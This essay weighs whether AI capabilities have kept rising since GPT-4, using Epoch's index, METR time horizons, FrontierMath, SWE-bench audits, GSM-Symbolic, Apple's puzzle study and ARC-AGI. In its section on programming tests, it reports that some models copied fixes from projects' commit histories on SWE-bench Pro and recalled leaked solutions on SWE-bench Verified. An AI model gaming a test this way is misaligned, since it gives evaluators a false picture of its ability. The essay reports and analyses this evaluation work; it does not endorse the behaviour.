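Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Comparing GPT-4 with a model from 2026 therefore means joining several benchmarks together. Epoch does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how. It uses item response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

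1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 126 should score about 20%, a model at 150 about 73%, and a model at 166 about 93%. The first gain of 24 index points raises the score by 53 percentage points, and the next gain of 16 raises it by only 20. Because the formula allows for saturation, going from 86% to 92% on any benchmark that fits it takes about the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 65%.

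The slope determines how quickly a benchmark saturates as models improve. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more to do the same on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI's software uses scores from more than 50 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. GPT-4 and the newest models have few tests in common, but models released between them took both old and new tests, so Epoch can compare them indirectly. The method uses only scores, not release dates or training budgets, so it does not assume that newer models are better. Epoch acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, and adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards to reduce the effect. The scale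 is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful.

The figures below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, except the last row, which comes from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also published by Epoch. Epoch refits the index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change by a point or so between editions.

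| Model | Released | Index | Gain on previous leader | Gain on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 23.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 36.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 2 | 40 |

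The critics were right that progress was slow in the first year. Between March 2023 and May 2024 the best score rose by less than three points, well within the uncertainty about GPT-4's own score (Epoch's 90% interval is 120.8 to 130.1). Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, while the best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, improved by about 6 points a year.

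The index also supports the reports about Orion. Released as GPT-4.5, Orion scored 137.6, five points below o1, which was ten weeks older. The very large pre-training run produced a better model than GPT-4, but a reasoning model had already done better still. This fits Newport's account of companies changing their methods, but not his conclusion that the changes brought only narrow gains, unless the index's benchmarks are themselves too narrow.

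The last two columns of the table support Lovely's point about frequent releases. GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points above the previous leader but almost 24 above GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held first place for 352 days. Another 17 models led the index between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The average step was about two points, so anyone who compared each new model only with the one before would have been disappointed almost every time. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so the real number of leaders may be somewhat smaller.

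### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in human working time, which is easier to interpret than index points. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task that METR predicts an AI agent will complete with a given reliability, where length is the time human experts take. The 50% horizon is quoted most often.

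Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure:

1. METR runs each model about eight times on each task in its collection, which consists of more than a hundred software tasks. It uses the same agent software for most models.
2. Skilled people do the tasks too, and METR records how long they take.
3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
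4. The 50% horizon is the length of task at which that curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour, and 20% of those that take four hours. Its 50% horizon is one hour. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and the model may finish much faster. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails at half of 12-hour tasks, a far lower success rate than an employer would expect of a person.

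Using figures available in 2025, Lovely reported horizons of nine seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-4's horizon was about 33 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was about 27 times GPT-4's, so the second increase was proportionally slightly smaller but took five months less. GPT-4's horizon was only about eight times that of GPT-3.5, the model that early ChatGPT users knew.

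These numbers depend heavily on the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new version of its test, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. GPT-4's horizon fell to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose to 214 minutes, so the gain between them went from 27-fold to about 61-fold. METR said the new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals, which shows how wide those intervals were. In March it corrected its method again, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The gain is large under any reasonable choice among these figures, but its exact size is uncertain.

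Later models have much longer time horizons. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's work, gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours. That is around 200 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, which works out to a doubling about every four and a half months. The summary gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026.

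METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the 50% point, it needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and few of its tasks are long enough. If a model succeeds at nearly all of METR's tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Time horizons can therefore saturate like any other benchmark. Mythos Preview was clearly far ahead of GPT-4, but METR's tasks can't show how far ahead of Opus 4.6 it was.

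The index and the time horizon agree quite well over the period when both work. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would equal just under five doublings, and the METR figures that Lovely used give the same result. Epoch got the rule by comparing the two series, so this match can confirm that they moved together but can't show whether they share a bias.

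There is some evidence that longer answers and better software around the model don't explain all of this progress. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning steps (their "chain of thought", or CoT). GPT-5.5, from April 2026, answered questions that take people about three minutes with 50% reliability, and this time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. The horizon on METR's tasks has grown far faster, so much of the recent gain probably does depend on extra computation or tools.

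### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. Epoch launched its hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

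The two scores come from different versions of the test, though. Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* collects Epoch's posts about the audit, which raised scores for all models and left their ranking broadly similar. Some of the rise since 2025 therefore comes from the correction.

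That part is probably small. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for any of them, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved about 9% of the sound problems. The real effect may differ, because 42% is the rate across all tiers and some errors may have been harmless, but the correction seems unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

OpenAI also has an advantage because it funded the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. But its rival Anthropic did almost as well. In June 2026 Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the easier tiers, according to ProPakistani, a technology news site.

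Hard mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answer. A score of 97.6% is strong evidence that models can now solve problems that were far beyond GPT-4, but it is weaker evidence about work whose answers a program can't check.

### Models released since October 2026

The newest models continue the pattern of frequent, mostly modest steps. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that during testing the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also says the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing the proof in a form a computer can verify. These are the company's claims about its own model, though outsiders can verify a computer-checked proof more easily than most claims of this kind.

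Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, compared with 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 56.3% for Fable 5.1, which was then about ten weeks old. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 41.4%. On RoboDojo, where models control a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1.

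OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scores models on its own composite index, which uses a different scale from Epoch's. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the new model scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra and came second to Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released the same day, matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. This is a large improvement in price, but it doesn't raise the maximum ability available. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's own results as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

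Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described as slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task. On its own, Neon would look like a sign of a plateau, as GPT-5 did.

### What the measurements can miss

An average can hide large differences between skills. Lee's breakdown of GPT-6 Astra shows a small example within Epoch's own index. Astra led overall, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164. On mathematics benchmarks alone, Astra scored 170. The problem is worse when the skills have less in common. Most people do almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have had the opposite profile, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both. An index built mostly from expert-level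 questions could rise for years while models kept making simple mistakes, so it doesn't answer the simple-error claim.

*General capability*, a forum post, makes a more basic criticism. Epoch says that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, but the post argues that the size of each interval depends on the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ points. It adds that the choice of tests depends substantially on the models available at the time. If researchers began writing more maths and programming tests just as reasoning models became good at them, the index would rise faster without an equal rise in general ability. That could explain part of the acceleration after September 2024. It is much harder to explain the whole 40-point rise that way, because GPT-4 does so badly on the newer tests.

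Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the index may overestimate some models as a result. METR's horizons have a similar weakness, because they cover software tasks that can be clearly scored, and real work is often harder to score. Lovely himself pointed to other METR research, in which AI-written code that had passed automated tests still needed a lot of work before it was usable. In another METR experiment, AI tools seemed to slow programmers down, though the programmers thought they were working faster.

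The last limit concerns the speed of improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that AI ability had risen but its rate of improvement had not. Epoch's data fit this quite closely. The straight line that Epoch fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026 gives a score of 165.3 for 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Astra scored 166. Naam's point counts against people who expect AI to improve itself ever faster, but it does not support the critics' case, because a plateau would require the rate of improvement to fall.

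Whether progress looks steady also depends on the unit. A gain of fourteen points a year is a straight line on Epoch's index, but every five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, so the time horizon doubles about every four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets, because they could then no longer expand it quickly by moving computation from other uses.

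There is also reason to expect progress to speed up. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that in November 2026 METR estimated AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If that is right, and if faster research leads to better models, Epoch's line should begin to bend upwards, though it had not done so as of September.

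## Whether higher test scores mean better reasoning

A model's test score can rise because the model reasons better, but also because test questions leaked into its training data or because it practiced heavily on similar questions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think practice explains a good deal of the rise in scores. They argue that as more money has come to depend on benchmark results, developers have more often trained models on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them. These models then do worse in real settings that differ only modestly from the test. If practice is the main reason scores have risen, higher scores are poor evidence of better core intelligence.

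### Two programming tests under audit

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. Many of the original problems turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them and built a set of 500 that seemed sound. Scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

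By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the test had reached a limit. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138, was a test that required one particular way of writing the fix. In one case the hidden tests required a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

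That makes 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the set. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a flawless programmer would score about 84%. The best model scored only three points below that, so the slow progress on this test is poor evidence that models had stopped improving at programming.

Models sometimes had the inside knowledge, though, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid usernames, and the line numbers where it belonged, from only a problem's ID. The audit gives examples but no count, so it's unclear how much of any model's score came from memory.

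Faulty questions increase the advantage a model gets from leaked answers. If a test requires a function name that the question never mentions, a model that works out its own fix fails, while one that remembers the original fix passes easily. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned the release in which the project added a parameter that the hidden tests required. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, but a gain among the top scores could easily come from remembering the test better.

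OpenAI told developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer test with longer, more realistic tasks. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that the best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and human engineers separately reviewed 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes one user's audit of the full set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The figures are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

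Much of the reported rise in scores remains after allowing for the broken tasks found in the audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones are worth at most 70 points, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks. The rise is smallest if the early leader earned all its points on sound tasks and the later one passed every broken task. Even then, the share of sound tasks solved rose from 33% to 72%, or from 35% to 70% with the engineers' higher count of broken tasks.

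This calculation can't account for cheating on sound tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. These models found the answer while working rather than recalling it, but they didn't reason about the bug either. When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for memorised answers, it found fewer and milder cases than in the older test, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

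### Changing the numbers in school problems

Another way to detect memorisation is to change a familiar question so that the old answer no longer works but the method does. The best-known attempt is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the Apple paper that Marcus mentioned to Hoffmann. It started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. It turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions. It also included harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a version with an added clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

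They tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3-mini are small models from Google and Microsoft, and o1-preview was OpenAI's first reasoning model.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
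| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names and numbers lowered most models' scores a little, which Mirzadeh and colleagues read as a hint of contamination. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores much more. In one question Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Putting eight worked examples of the same question in the prompt didn't help most models. The researchers concluded that models match a question to patterns in their training data and can't do genuine logical reasoning. They supposed that every number had mattered in nearly all the problems the models were trained on.

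In the published objection, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argued that the Apple team had treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact, when it was only an estimate from a sample. On 100 questions, random variation can easily move a score of 96% by two points either way, so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points might be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the right test depends on one's assumptions, and conceded that under Ivanova's assumptions their results for new names and numbers were not significant. The objection removes most of the evidence of contamination in the strongest models, but it doesn't affect the last column, where GPT-4o lost 32 points.

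That column shows a real weakness, but it's less clear what the models are weak at. Teachers rarely put an irrelevant number in a word problem, so a child who has learned this might also subtract the small kiwis. The paper compares the models with what one would expect of a pupil who understood the mathematics, not with pupils' measured results.

The table also provides evidence against the plateau argument. If better scores came only from familiarity with the questions, newer models should have lost as much as older ones when the questions changed. Adding two conditions lowered GPT-4o's score by seven points, o1-preview's by two, and the small models' by more than 40. When the questions included an irrelevant clause, o1-preview made 39% fewer errors than GPT-4o, which was four months older. The Apple team thought its results suggested that more training data would not improve models' reasoning.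 That may be true, but training models to write out their steps did improve their results on this test. The paper's results end with o1-preview, so they cover the first reasoning models but not the models of 2026.

### Apple's puzzles

Apple researchers returned to the question in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which got far more attention. It begins with results on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was easier, but the models tested did worse. One possible reason is that the 2024 questions had been on the web long enough to be included in the models' training data.

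To get away from published questions, they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line have to change places.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
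- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

A simulator checked every move. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, the versions of each that don't write out long reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each attempted every puzzle size 25 times, without tools such as a programming environment.

The reasoning models did well on puzzles up to a certain size and then failed almost every time on larger ones, which Shojaee and colleagues called an "accuracy collapse". Near that size the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. The collapse came at about the same size even when the prompt contained the full procedure for solving the puzzle and the model only had to carry it out.

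Lawsen (2025) replied to the paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus model with most of the writing. He made three main objections. First, listing every move of a large Tower of Hanoi takes more text than the models are allowed to produce, and some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Second, the models got zero on some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, because a boat for three people is too small for six or more pairs. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the list of 32,767 moves, nearly all the answers were right, though he acknowledged that he ran only a few trials.

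In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing cases and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They defended the rest, and they had the better argument about output length. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to solve 12 disks, but the models were already failing at eight. With eight disks, they typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, rather than stopping early.

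Accuracy can collapse suddenly even if reasoning doesn't, however. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, will finish a 5-disk tower in 73% of attempts and an 8-disk tower in 8%. Many people would also slip somewhere if they had to write out the 255 moves for 8 disks without touching them. Shojaee and colleagues do have evidence that the error rate wasn't constant, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

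The argument over programs was inconclusive. Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that programs for these puzzles are standard textbook material, so writing one may only show that the model remembers it. They are right, but this also limits what their own test can show. If the model already knows the method, listing a thousand moves tests whether it can carry out the steps without a mistake, which is a fairly small part of reasoning.

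River Crossing is the paper's best evidence for the critics. With three pairs, the puzzle takes only 11 moves, too few for length to explain failure, yet the models mostly failed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong around the fourth move, though it was almost perfect on the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. If so, the models' success would depend on how often they had seen similar problems, as Marcus's theory of distribution shift predicts.

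All of these models date from the first months of 2025 or earlier. The paper therefore shows that the first generation of reasoning models was unreliable on long or unfamiliar puzzles. It tests only that generation, so it can't show that such models have stopped improving.

### A review of reasoning failures

In early 2026, Marcus pointed to broader evidence, a new review from Caltech and Stanford, in his newsletter post *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*. He said the review found problems with reasoning in the latest systems "everywhere they looked". He disclosed that he had worked with Noah Goodman, one of the review's three authors, at his first company.

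*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews several hundred studies and sorts the failures in them by type of reasoning and type of failure. It traces some failures to the design of language models. Others are specific to a particular field of use, and others are cases where a model gets a question right and then gets it wrong after a trivial rewording. One design failure is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned from its training text that A is B often can't answer a question that requires knowing that B is A. Researchers found this in GPT models in 2023, and later work attributed it to training models only to predict the next word. Models also fail at combining two facts they know separately, at multiplying long numbers and at working out what another person believes.

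Song and colleagues' paper is dated 2026, but most of the studies it covers date from 2023 to 2025. The newest models that its main text discusses by name are OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, from the end of 2024 and January 2025, and newer models had replaced both by the time Marcus wrote. Song and colleagues describe clear progress from GPT-3 to o1-mini on tests of understanding what other people believe, though they think the ability is still brittle. They also say the field needs a permanent collection of known failures to run on each new model, so that researchers can see which ones persist.

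A further difficulty with lists of this kind is that the explanations for wrong answers can be unreliable even when the count is trustworthy. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (November 2026) describes an attempt to sort models' wrong answers to questions in eleven languages into categories of reasoning failure. AI judges and native speakers agreed closely about whether an answer was wrong, scoring between 0.85 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored only between 0.05 and 0.35 on which kind of failure it was. In two of the languages, a translator had left a necessary clause out of a question, and the AI judge recorded a reasoning failure when the models correctly solved the question as translated.

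### ARC-AGI, a test made to defeat memory

François Chollet, then a Google researcher, introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Memory helps little because every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores aren't public. Most people find the puzzles easy because the rules require only basic ideas such as objects and counting, not language or schooling. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, says in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that it aims for puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI".

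*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores on the first version of the ARC puzzles stayed below 20% until 2024. GPT-4 and its immediate successors were therefore hardly better at them than much earlier programs, which was one of the critics' best arguments. Scores then rose fast, and the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the puzzles with ARC-AGI-2, whose rules combine several steps. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% by July 2026.

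A rise from 3% to 92.5% in fourteen months is very hard to explain by leaked answers. A more serious possibility is that developers trained their models on similar puzzles, since the format was public and they could generate any number of them. The strongest programs also gained from doing extra work at answer time. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the best entries in the 2025 competition proposed a solution, checked it against the examples, and repeated this until the solution fitted them.

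The next version, ARC-AGI-3, tested the practice explanation by changing the format completely. The system enters a small game-like environment with no instructions and has to work out by experiment what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every environment, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. This result favoured the critics at the time, because those systems included models that did well on the earlier grids, and their skill at grids had not carried over to a new kind of unfamiliar problem.

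The March figure was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. The test compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed, so a system that solves an environment with many unnecessary actions gets little credit. The percentages are therefore not shares of environments solved, and a score of 62.7% still means that Astra was a good deal less efficient than people.

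The same day, ARC Prize reported a second score for Astra, 99.9%, from the same model run with a different harness, the code around the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and the foundation considers the score from that harness, 62.7%, the one to compare with other models. The 99.9% run used a Provider Adapter harness, which let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing context, the earlier text that the model can still see. These features help in a long game because a record of hundreds of moves soon becomes too long or too cluttered to use, and only some of it can be kept.

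OpenAI described the result as saturating the test. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Both scores come from the same day, so the 37-point gap between them shows how much a model's result can depend on the code around it, as Marcus has argued, rather than progress over time. But that code manages notes, and the model still has to find out what the game is and how to win it. Even with the neutral harness, the best score had risen from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months.

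Developers may have trained their models on interactive games once they knew the new format. That remains the best objection to interpreting this rise as a gain in core intelligence, and only another change of format could test it.

### Work with no answer to remember

The cleanest way to rule out memorisation is to test a model on problems that nobody has solved, such as the hundreds that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that the model had found published solutions that he hadn't known about. This was a useful literature search, but not new mathematics. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved one of the problems more or less on their own, and nobody could find an earlier solution.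 A problem listed as open may already have been solved, but some of these results are new, so the models can't have memorised them.

AI agents have done less well at AI research itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two good papers that had not yet been published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. They did all the programming and ran the experiments without help, but made no substantial progress on either question. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both. A repeat of one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

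This is a better test than the usual ones, because most evaluations of AI research use narrow tasks with answers that a program can check, and conference reviewers give erratic verdicts on AI-written papers. But it has only two questions, and graders who had already worked out their own answers may have been hard on a different approach. Still, it fits the pattern in the programming and mathematics results. Models do very well when they can check whether they have succeeded, but much less well when they have to judge which idea is worth pursuing.

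Paid work is harder still. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people judged whether the results were as good as the freelancers'. The figure of about 2.5% that Marcus quoted in January 2026 comes from this study. He called it a share of jobs, but it is a share of projects, and it describes agents from the autumn of 2025. Agents with high benchmark scores rarely produced work that a client would accept, which is strong evidence against treating those scores as a measure of general ability. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a project can fail over a missing file or an ugly drawing as well as a bad argument. And without GPT-4's scores on the same projects, a low figure can't show whether ability has been rising.

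The evidence now counts strongly against the broad form of the reasoning claim. The strongest evidence is ARC-AGI, because it was the kind of test critics favored, models could not have learned its answers in advance, and scores had been close to zero. Contamination has clearly inflated some results, but it can't account for gains on hidden puzzles or new proofs. The narrower claim about core intelligence is harder to dismiss, since better models also use more computation and better software, and some of their skill may come from practice on similar tasks.

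A fairly easy experiment would help show whether higher scores come from practice on similar questions. Apple published the templates behind GSM-Symbolic, so anyone can generate fresh questions from them, add the same irrelevant clauses, and test both GPT-4o and the models of late 2026. If the newest models still subtracted the small kiwis about as often as GPT-4o, the critics would have much better evidence.

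## Whether longer thinking at answer time counts as greater intelligence

A model can score higher, even on questions it has never seen, by doing more work before answering. Hoel thinks such gains are not gains in intelligence. In his November 2024 essay for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he argued that progress after GPT-4 came first from better prompts, which got models to write out their steps, and then from search, which means producing many possible answers and choosing among them. AI researchers also relied on search in the 1970s, 80s and 90s, and Hoel cited the 1973 Lighthill Report, which warned that the number of possibilities to search would explode.

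He wrote that however long the search, you are "fundamentally bounded by the place you started", meaning the model that proposes the answers. He thought those models were stuck a little above GPT-4. He asked whether one Einstein or 1,000 physics undergraduates would be more likely to make a breakthrough in physics, and chose Einstein, unless one of the undergraduates was an "Einstein-in-waiting".

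Hoel's "search" covers three techniques: voting among several answers, using a checker to pick a correct one, and training the model to reason at greater length. His argument fits voting much better than it fits training.

### Voting and checking

Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and a program takes the majority answer from five attempts. The vote is right if at least three attempts are:

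10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If the model gets the question right 40% of the time, a majority vote over five attempts is right 32% of the time. Voting makes the model's most common answer even more common, whether or not it is correct. When a question has many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with fewer votes. If no two wrong attempts ever matched, two correct attempts out of five would be enough, and 40% would become 66%. But a vote can't reliably find an answer that the model gives less often than a particular wrong one, so in that case Hoel's bound holds almost exactly.

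When a reliable checker is available, such as a program that verifies proofs, a model needs only one correct attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts therefore has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

By the same formula, if *p* is zero, no number of attempts will help, so even a million of Hoel's undergraduates would fail if none had any chance of making the breakthrough. If *p* is merely small, success depends on how many attempts the budget allows. If each of his undergraduates had one chance in a thousand, and an experiment could show who was right, the group would succeed 63% of the time.

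In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small version of Meta's Llama 3 attempt 128 maths problems up to 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.4% after 10,000. But the researchers could not reliably pick out the right answers, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored them. The best improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

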